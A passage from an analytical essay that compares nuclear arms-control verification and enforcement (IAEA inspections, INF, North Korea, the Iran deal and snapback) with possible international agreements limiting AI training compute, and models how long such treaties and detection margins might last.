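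The Additional Protocol only partly closed the gap. Adopting it is voluntary, and many states haven't done so. In 2021 it was in force in 132 states, and the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities. The agency also still depends on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries. In North Korea, Syria and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had powers it gained after the country lost a war.

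Baker finds it hopeful that governments can begin with a weak inspection system and strengthen it later, as they did with all of the strongest nuclear systems. But the improvement took a near miss and then six years of work. If the first project that an AI regime missed produced a catastrophic model, governments might have no chance to improve the regime.

### What satellites saw at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles and relied entirely on national technical means for verification. It required each side to build any new large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because such radars might also have guided interceptors in a nationwide defence.

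Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how the Soviet Union broke this rule by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, because the site was convenient. The United States spotted the construction and raised it in 1983 at the commission the two countries had set up to discuss compliance. Soviet officials replied that the radar was meant to track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviet Union dismantled the unfinished radar.

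Analysts could check this rule from space because it depended only on where a radar stood and which way it faced, not on what the radar was for. A duty to declare large data centres has the same advantage.

But a rule that is easy to check may catch violations that hardly matter. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors and could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory. Satellites established where the radar was, but politics largely determined how much importance it was given. The United States made its accusation public soon after announcing a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. The Soviet Union also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, but *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (Stefanovich, 2020) points out that these complaints never became as prominent.

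### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own intelligence. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in 2021 for CSBA, an American defence think tank, that Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop missiles with ranges the treaty banned. One of them was the 9M729 cruise missile.

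The United States took about five years to accuse Russia, partly because Russia split its tests between two kinds of launcher. American intelligence officials said that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and neither test alone proved a violation. A state could similarly disguise one long AI training run by reporting it as several short ones.

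By 2018 Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's intermediate-range force before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because it probably caught the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage. That seems right for missiles, which a state has to build and deploy one at a time. This precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a state that has trained a model can run thousands of copies within days.

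Russia's leaders had also given an earlier warning, which took no satellites to detect. The defence minister complained about the treaty to American officials in 2005 and 2007, and President Putin attacked it publicly in 2007. They objected that China, Pakistan and Iran were free to build missiles that Russia was not. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that secret cheating is illegitimate but may show that a deal has become unbalanced and needs adjusting. An AI agreement that bound only the United States and China could become unbalanced in the same way if a third country began to catch up.

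### Open breakout in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA begin full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Inspectors analysed samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated more, over about three years. American intelligence thought the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to see two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision.

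Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant, and inspectors stayed to watch them. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 withdrew from the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that one day was enough because it had already served nearly all of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

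The inspectors did their job well, finding the discrepancy within months of arriving and 14 years before the test. The final breakout was public for almost four years before the test. Other governments had ample warning but didn't prevent the bomb.

A breakout in AI could leave other states much less time. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents in its declared data centres could perform 10²⁶ operations within 29 days of withdrawing from an agreement. Requiring three months' notice would help only if the state left those chips idle, or let inspectors stay, until the notice ran out.

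### Where inspection worked

The INF Treaty also provides the best example of rivals inspecting each other continuously. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It went on making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, part of which looked much like the SS-20. Forbidden and permitted work could therefore go on in the same building, and anyone watching a declared data centre has the same problem.

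Inspectors under the INF Treaty checked every truck that left the missile factory at Votkinsk, but they had no right to move freely inside, which kept most of the factory's secrets safe. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, and there is no public evidence that a banned missile ever got past the inspectors at Votkinsk. The 9M729 missile came later and from a different manufacturer, so it was not a failure of these inspections. But the method was expensive, and the negotiators of New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, reportedly left it out because they thought it was not very useful.

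Gate inspectors could probably keep track of chips, because moving 10,000 of them takes trucks. They would have much more trouble with models, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors would have to watch the data cables and the staff as well as the trucks.

South Africa shows what inspectors can establish when a government wants to prove that it has disarmed. It secretly built six nuclear bombs while outside the NPT, so this was not cheating. It then took them apart and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared years of operating records from the uranium enrichment plant with the material South Africa had declared, questioned staff and visited the sites they asked to see. They found no sign that the government had held back any bombs or material.

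The inspectors could do this because uranium can't be copied, so they could estimate how much the plant had produced and compare that with what remained. This method can't confirm that a state has deleted an AI model, because the state could open its records, hand over every chip it had used for training and still keep a copy of the weights. An AI agreement meant to stop a dangerous model from spreading probably has to act before the model exists.

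### How long the cheats stayed hidden

The cases of cheating show only roughly how quickly monitoring has worked in practice, because several of the starting dates are uncertain.

| Violation | Time before exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 years after signing | A defector |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | 10 years | Inspections after a lost war |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 5 years | American intelligence on its flight tests |
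| Krasnoyarsk radar | 4 years | Satellites |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 3 years, but only months after inspectors arrived | Chemical analysis of samples |

In every case, exposure took longer than the 290 days that a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need to reach 10²⁶ operations. Most of the weapons took years to develop, so late exposure still left time to respond, but not in the Soviet biological case.

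States that cheated have also tended to avoid the facilities that inspectors were watching. In about 50 years of standard IAEA inspections, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from an inspected facility. Four states built secret facilities instead, and the inspections missed them. This fits the earlier argument that a cheating state will exploit the weakest check.

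### What the record can't show

Baker found that the strongest system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but those systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three attempts, a system that catches only 37% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So the record rules out a very poor system but can't show that detection is close to certain.

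It also leaves out undiscovered cheating. Baker gives two reasons to think there hasn't been much in the nuclear field. A state that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The Soviet biological programme shows that the first reason doesn't apply to every weapon. It might not apply to AI either, since a state could gain more by keeping a model secret and using it for research, espionage or military planning.

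Compliance is hard to interpret too, because states tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep. Podvig and Woolf point out that both superpowers had lost much of their enthusiasm for missile defence before they agreed to limit it in 1972, so their later restraint is weak evidence that satellites deterred cheating. The INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, are better tests because they required real cuts. START I removed almost half the warheads on the weapons it covered. But relations had improved before the two countries agreed to either treaty, so the inspectors may have been confirming a change of policy that would have lasted for a while without them.

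An AI agreement that constrained two rivals in a race would be a harder test than most of these treaties, because both governments would have to give up something they still wanted while suspecting that the other wanted it too.

### Whether cheating ended cooperation

Sceptics argue that arms-control treaties restrain democracies and give their rivals cover to cheat. Edelman describes Soviet violations as a constant of the Cold War and attributes part of the problem to the difference between open and closed societies. Journalists, opposition politicians and courts make it hard for the United States to hide a large violation, while Moscow has faced much less scrutiny of this kind. The same concern would apply to an AI agreement with China, although much American AI work happens inside private companies, which also keep secrets.

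Perkovich agrees that Russia has tended to cheat but adds that the United States has tended to withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran while the other side was complying. A rival planning for the long term has to worry about both cheating and withdrawal, since either can end the protection a treaty gives it, though withdrawal at least comes with notice.

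Egel and Vaynman (2021) are more optimistic in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, where they argue that cooperation has often survived violations. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it broke SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons, with a new missile and encrypted test data. The two superpowers still negotiated the INF Treaty and began work on START I. Egel and Vaynman also think a treaty can be worth keeping for the information it provides, even if one party cheats. However, they argue from selected examples and don't count how often cooperation survived across all known violations.

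The Krasnoyarsk dispute gives some support to both sides. The INF Treaty went ahead in 1987 while the radar was still standing. But the United States told Moscow it would sign no new strategic weapons agreement until the Soviet Union corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. The Soviet Union did so, and START I followed in 1991. Cooperation survived in part because the United States made the next treaty depend on that correction.

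The biological weapons case is more troubling. When President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, the British had already shared Pasechnik's revelations with Washington, but Bush didn't bring them up. He had other urgent business, including the future of Germany. The two governments signed START I in 1991, before Moscow had admitted anything. Egel and Vaynman could reasonably take this as further evidence that cooperation survives cheating, and Dodge could reasonably take it as evidence that democratic leaders play down violations when they want a treaty.

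A treaty can survive violations without keeping its members secure. Podvig and Woolf suggest that the nuclear balance may have been robust enough to withstand some violations, because neither superpower could have escaped retaliation by hiding a few extra missiles. American negotiators therefore aimed to detect cheating while it was still too small to matter militarily. If a single secret training run could produce a catastrophic or decisive model, one violation would be enough to destroy the other members' security, even if the treaty survived.

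### Between missiles and biology

Missile treaties have a much better record than the ban on biological weapons, so it matters whether AI is more like missiles or biological weapons. It shares some features with each.

| | Missiles | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a satellite can see** | Silos, large factories and test flights | Buildings that look like ordinary laboratories | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
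| **Civilian use of the same equipment** | Little, apart from space launches | Medicine, farming and brewing | Almost every industry |
| **Making more once one exists** | A factory has to build each one | A small sample can grow into a stockpile | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| **Testing** | Long flights that rivals can track | Mostly indoors | Inside a data centre |

AI most resembles missiles while a state is still gathering the means to build it, because large data centres are hard to hide and, as Baker notes, the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than uranium's.

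Missile treaties also suggest a way to make hiding harder. In data on 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven bans on concealment and ten promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. The United States and China could make similar promises about data centres. Disguising a cooling system would then be a violation, whatever the chips were used for.

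Inside the data centre, verifying AI is more like verifying biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe point out that some of the microbes used in weapons also have peaceful uses, so finding one doesn't prove much. A cluster of AI chips is just as ambiguous, and it doesn't shed telltale particles as an enrichment plant does, so inspectors would have to understand the work being done on it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire people who could tell when an operator was lying.

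Insiders would then matter at least as much as they did in the Soviet case, and governments could do more to encourage them to come forward. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest financial rewards, citing an American case in which three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. American law protected those informants, but somebody reporting a secret state project might need asylum for their whole family.

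AI most resembles biological weapons once a dangerous model exists. Inspectors can count a state's missiles and watch it destroy them, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model, just as they couldn't confirm that a Soviet laboratory had kept no samples in a freezer.

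## Whether commitments would hold after a violation and over decades

A government that catches its rival cheating still has to make the rival regret it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect violations. He argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can discourage or absorb the response.

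Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already sorted the consequences of being caught into four kinds:

- World opinion turns against the cheat.
- The injured country reacts politically.
- The injured country takes military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement.
- The injured country goes beyond restoring that situation, with further military and political measures.

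Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001). He thought sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies by punishing something already done. Threatening only to restore the military balance was also weak, because a cheat could reason that it would win if it got away with the violation and be no worse off than before if it didn't. Iklé therefore thought the injured country had to be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

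The deterrence rule given earlier is *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of detection, *G* is the gain from cheating and *L* is the loss if caught. If the only penalty is a return to the old arms race, and the cheat didn't much value the agreement, *L* is close to zero and detection would have to be almost certain. The rule also assumes that detection leads to punishment. If rivals detect 90% of violations but punish only 60% of those they detect, a cheat has a 54% chance of being punished, just above the 50% needed when the gain and the loss are equal.

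### How the four responses had fared by 2001

Roberts found that governments had far more ways to respond to violations than in 1961. The United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, several of which had their own bodies for handling disputes, and states had learned to impose sanctions together. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping bring about North Korea's nuclear concessions in the 1990s. But Roberts found few cases in which a determined cheat had returned to compliance without regime change.

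World opinion was hard to mobilise because other countries often doubted American evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to impose penalties.

The Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its banned weapons and backed the inspectors for several years. Then some permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade. American leaders also hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, even if inspectors found no weapons, which left him little reason to cooperate. Roberts counted Iraq as a failure. But since Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, the pressure had probably achieved more than anyone outside the country knew.

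Restoring the old balance was sometimes impossible. The United States wasn't going to rebuild the biological arsenal it had given up in 1969 just because Russia had kept one. A country that had paused AI training, by contrast, could restart within days. That would protect it from falling behind, but it would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

### Iran: a bargain that failed while the monitoring worked

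In 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran would run only 5,060 centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and keep at most 300 kilograms of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

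The inspections were unusually intrusive. IAEA inspectors could visit Iran's nuclear plants daily and used meters and electronic seals that reported in real time (Findlay, 2024, *Iran and Nuclear Verification*). They found that Iran kept to the main limits, apart from disputes over matters such as its stock of heavy water. One gap relevant to AI is that, by 2024, the agency had still not reported on whether Iran was complying with the deal's ban on computer modelling of nuclear explosives and some related work.

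President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year and then broke them one by one, mostly in the open, to press the Europeans for the economic relief it had been promised. By November 2019 it had exceeded the limits on enrichment and on its uranium stock. In January 2020 it stopped observing the limit on centrifuges, and in February 2021 it ended most of the extra monitoring. It later enriched uranium to 60%.

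The deal had kept Iran about 12 months away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By December 2020 that time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). Findlay cites an estimate by Kelsey Davenport, the association's director of nonproliferation policy, that the time later fell to less than a week, though building the weapon would take another one to two years.

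Monitoring did not fail in the Iran nuclear deal. Everyone knew that the United States had left and that Iran had then broken the limits, but inspectors could not make the United States keep its commitments.

Iran's experience adds a term to the deterrence rule, because a state has less reason to comply if it expects punishment anyway. Let *q* be the chance that a cheat is caught and punished, and *f* the chance that a complying state suffers the same penalty. Complying is then the better choice when

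(*q* − *f*) × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*.

If the gain and the loss are equal and *q* is 70%, a state should comply only while *f* is below 40%. After May 2018, Iran faced American sanctions whatever it did, so only the hope of European relief gave it a reason to hold back.

Critics could answer that the deal deserved to fail. Most of its limits on enrichment would have expired after 10 to 15 years, and Findlay suspects that Iran's leaders saw it partly as a way to gain nuclear experience while they waited. Accurate monitoring doesn't make up for bad terms, but the American withdrawal brought forward the danger these critics feared, that Iran would enrich uranium without those limits.

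### Bombing and "snapback"

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over 12 days. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The bombing also kept inspectors from visiting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about that plant on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

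Britain, France and Germany then used the deal's main penalty, known as snapback. UN sanctions normally need a Security Council vote, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Under snapback, as Mishra (2025) explains in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. On 19 September 2025, a resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Chinese and Russian attempt to gain six more months also got four.

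This was a clever way around the veto, which had worried Baruch in 1946. But Henry Wallace's objection still applied, because each country had to enforce the sanctions at its own ports and banks. Britain said that every UN member was obliged to comply. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that Russia's ambassador said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and that Iran called the move void.

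Snapback was also one-sided. If Iran had used it to complain about the American withdrawal, UN sanctions would have returned on Iran itself. Two rivals of similar strength would be unlikely to sign an AI agreement on those terms.

The sanctions weakened the remaining monitoring. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in early September to resume inspections, but Iran planned to suspend that agreement once the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors had still returned to many undamaged sites by November, the IAEA (2025) told its board.

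### The war of 2026 and the loss of access

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA had to stop all inspections in the country that month, and in June resumed them only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA (2026) said it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. If Iran enriched this uranium further, it would be enough for about ten bombs, based on Davenport's figure of 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium per bomb.

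On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they missed their 60-day deadline for a final agreement. By September Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 12 November Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) also described regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to store its enriched uranium.

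As of 19 November, Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025, and Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical reason for the delay. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. Najafi had a point about what started the disruption, but Iran's safeguards agreement still requires it to admit the inspectors.

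The attacks did more damage to Iran's centrifuges than sanctions or diplomacy had. They also left other governments knowing less about Iran's uranium than they did in May 2025. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, since it would destroy the chips but leave other governments unsure whether a copy of the model had survived.

### Making AI commitments enforceable

Negotiators could try to avoid these problems by settling the response to a violation before anyone cheats. Four kinds of measure might help.

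| Measure | Who could refuse to carry it out | Would it bring back a central authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded penalties agreed in advance | Any government that would lose trade or goodwill by imposing them | Not if each state judges for itself, but partly if a panel decides |
| Stopping chip supplies or market access | Governments and companies in the supplier countries | Not formally, though a few supplier countries would hold most of the power |
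| Chips that need a joint licence to run | Either government, by not signing, or the chips' owner, by breaking the lock | Not while the two governments hold separate keys |
| Shared control of key facilities | The state whose territory they are on | Yes, for those facilities |

Graded penalties would make small violations easier to punish. Snapback restored six Security Council resolutions at once, and the Europeans waited almost six years after Iran's first major breaches before using it. An AI agreement could instead set extra inspections as the penalty for a late declaration, a halt to training at the site for a refused inspection, and the loss of chip supplies for a hidden data centre. It should also set out how a violator can get each penalty lifted. Saddam Hussein had no assurance that complying would get sanctions lifted, and Trump's remark about Iran's money suggests that a government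 imposing a penalty may come to prefer keeping it to making a deal.

Under an AI agreement, training would have to stop before a dispute over a suspected violation was settled. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed 65 days in total, 35 for settling a dispute and 30 for the Security Council. Even the 30 days that snapback took in 2025 would be too long for AI, because a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Requiring training to stop as soon as an inspector raised a serious concern would solve this, but it would also let a rival cause costly delays with false accusations. The agreement could limit how often each side may use the rule, or make the accuser pay for the lost time if the concern proves unfounded.

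Cutting off a state's supply of AI chips is a more powerful threat than most trade sanctions because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that governments could in the worst case halt the production of new AI chips, and two of the eight proposals it compares would cap production. But a cut-off works slowly, since the chips a state already has would keep running. The leading suppliers are also in the United States and friendly countries, so the United States could threaten China with a cut-off but China could not make the same threat in return. China would have to withhold something else, such as access to its market. The American threat will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

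A joint licence would work much faster. Each chip's firmware would stop the chip when its licence expired, until it received a new one signed by both governments. As with snapback, permission would lapse unless the parties acted to keep it. Three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include such licences, which don't need the chip to be online, and four include a switch for turning chips off.

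The length of the licence would determine how much computing a state could do after breaking the agreement. With a fresh seven-day licence, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before the licence expired, a quarter of what a 10²⁶-operation training run needs. A million could finish the run in three days. Licences that each covered a fixed number of operations would therefore be safer than licences that covered a number of days.

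Either government could shut down the other's data centres during a dispute about something else, such as tariffs or Taiwan. A single licence covering both countries' chips would make this less tempting, because a government that refused to sign would stop its own chips too. A shared licence would still favour whichever country depended less on AI. The two governments could also exempt chips that only run existing models, so that a refusal stopped new training but did not disrupt hospitals and banks. They would then have to verify that the exempt chips did no training.

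The owner of a licensed chip would have physical possession of it and could try to break the lock that enforces the licence. Shared control of the largest training sites would be harder to evade, since foreign staff would be in the building and could cut the power. But the host could expel them, much as Iran ended the International Atomic Energy Agency's extra monitoring in 2021. Putting the site in a neutral country would remove that option, but a great power would then depend on a small one for its most important computing. It would also re-create a small part of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, and raise the same question of who would defend the facilities.

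These measures can't force a great power to stay in an agreement once it has decided to leave, but they can make leaving slower, more visible and more damaging to that power. That may be enough if the other side uses the extra time to respond.

### How long agreements last

Even a well-enforced agreement has some chance of collapsing each year. If that chance is *p* and stays the same, the chance that the agreement survives *n* years is

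(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |

A treaty with a 1% risk of collapse each year is more likely than not to collapse within a century, though few governments would reject a treaty over a risk that small. The best-known nuclear agreements have collapsed at a higher rate.

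| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 (30 years) | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 (31 years) | The United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| New START | 2011–2026 (15 years) | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |
| NPT | Since 1970 (56 years) | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

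Three endings in about 132 years of operation is a rate of 2.3% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have a 79% chance of lasting ten years, a 50% chance of lasting thirty and a 10% chance of lasting a century.

The estimate is very rough. Adding the Iran deal, which the United States left after two years, raises the rate to 3%. Adding the Antarctic Treaty, which has allowed inspections since 1961 and is still in force, lowers it to about 1.5%. The Antarctic Treaty may be a poor guide to AI, because no government has had much to gain by breaking it. New START also ended partly because its text allowed only one extension.

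Expiry dates make agreements easier to sign, but they can also force a crisis. The right to use snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then, agree with Iran on an extension, or lose it.

The yearly risk of collapse may change over time. If it starts at 2% and halves every ten years, as governments come to rely on the agreement and officials learn to settle disputes, the agreement would have about a 67% chance of lasting indefinitely. The NPT's long life fits this pattern, but the INF Treaty collapsed in its fourth decade, after China and other countries outside it had built missiles of the kind it banned.

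The end of a treaty doesn't always lead to disaster. No nuclear war followed the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and governments can sometimes negotiate a replacement. If one in five collapses led to a catastrophe, a 2.3% yearly risk of collapse would mean a 0.46% yearly risk of catastrophe, and a 63% chance of avoiding one for a century. The share of collapses that lead to catastrophe might be higher for AI, because a state could complete a dangerous training run before diplomats first met.

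### For ever, or until AI can be made safe

These odds matter less if the agreement only has to buy time. Suppose researchers have a yearly chance *s* of finding a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, and the agreement has a yearly chance *p* of collapsing first. The chance that the safety methods arrive in time is roughly

*s* ÷ (*s* + *p*).

With *p* at 2.3%, the result is 81% if *s* is 10% and 47% if *s* is 2%. So faster safety research could do as much for security as a stronger treaty. But the two may conflict, because a strict ban on training could stop researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand.

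A safe method would protect everyone only if everyone used it. A government in a hurry might skip it, and another might train a perfectly controllable model to use as a weapon. Some verification would probably have to continue, but a lapse of a few months would be less dangerous if most of the world's AI was already safe and could help defend against the rest. It seems reasonable to plan for a strict agreement lasting one or two decades, followed by a lighter one with no fixed end.

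### The same arithmetic for a single authority

A single authority could also fail if members seceded, one of them defeated it in a war, or a faction captured it. Nobody can estimate these risks from experience, since no authority over all states has ever existed. Large unions of states offer only a loose comparison. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, and the American federal government lasted 72 before the Civil War. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, an authority would need to keep its yearly risk of failure to about 0.1%.

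An authority might still be more durable than a treaty, but it would take longer to build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world faces a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe without any arrangement, and that any failure of an arrangement is also a catastrophe. A mutual regime takes two years to set up and then has a 1% chance of failing each year, while an authority takes 20 years and then has a 0.2% chance.

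| Chance of no catastrophe after | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual regime | 79% | 58% | 35% |
| Single authority | 54% | 51% | 46% |
| Mutual regime for 20 years, then an authority | 79% | 74% | 67% |

On these figures, the mutual regime is the better choice if the world needs protection for less than about 66 years, and the authority is better if it needs protection for longer. Starting with the mutual regime and moving to the authority later is better than either alone, provided that the regime's success doesn't remove the pressure to build the authority.

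The table treats every failure as equally bad, which makes a single authority look better than it should. After a treaty fails, its former members may be able to negotiate another, but the capture of a single authority could be permanent, as Bostrom warned.

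## Whether verification can keep pace with capability

An agreement could stay in force but stop protecting anyone if the dangerous activity became too small for inspectors to find. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that this might happen with uranium enrichment, and something like this did happen. One enrichment building at Oak Ridge was half a mile long, and its pumps pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which enriched the gas very slightly.

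Gas centrifuges made uranium enrichment easier to hide. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer held in the Soviet Union, helped develop a practical version in the 1950s. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes about 1.4 megawatts with the older method, gaseous diffusion, but only 30 kilowatts with modern centrifuges, about as much as 25 American homes use. The machines also fit in an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain and told the IAEA about it only in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France made it public.

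Inspection adapted slowly. In 1983 the main countries with centrifuge technology agreed to let inspectors visit centrifuge halls at short notice. The Additional Protocol added environmental sampling and workshop visits in 1997. These methods don't depend much on the size of the plant, but putting them in place took about forty years from Zippe's work. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, it will make the same fifty-fold drop in three and a half years.

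Verification could also fall behind for reasons other than more efficient training. Developers can get more out of a model by running it for longer, spread training over many small sites, and use AI to speed up AI research.

### How long the margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous training run that takes a month needs *C* chips today, that the need falls *g*-fold each year, and that inspectors can reliably find any site with at least *D* chips. The run will fit into a site they could miss after

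*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *D*) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

If *C* is 100,000, *D* is 10,000 (roughly the current floor for a site that nobody is hiding) and *g* is 3, the margin lasts about 2.1 years.

Even that is generous, because a cheating state doesn't need to finish the run in a month. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the same run today in 290 days. In the opening example, the other state needed 180 days to notice a suspicious site and respond. With *g* at 3, five months from now the hidden run would take less than 180 days, and the warning would no longer be timely.

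The detection floor may also rise. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, whose size depends on how much power a site uses. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site of the same size can hold more H100-equivalents each year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the margin shrinks from 2.1 years to 1.6. If a state could already conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, there would be no margin.

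### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody knows *g* very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that put it between 2 and 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about 10 once the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that *g* is between 2 and 50. The highest serious estimate, 60, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which traces how the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability has fallen over time. That estimate depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each level.

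| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Margin if the floor is 10,000 chips | Margin if the floor is 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | The example above | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 13 months |

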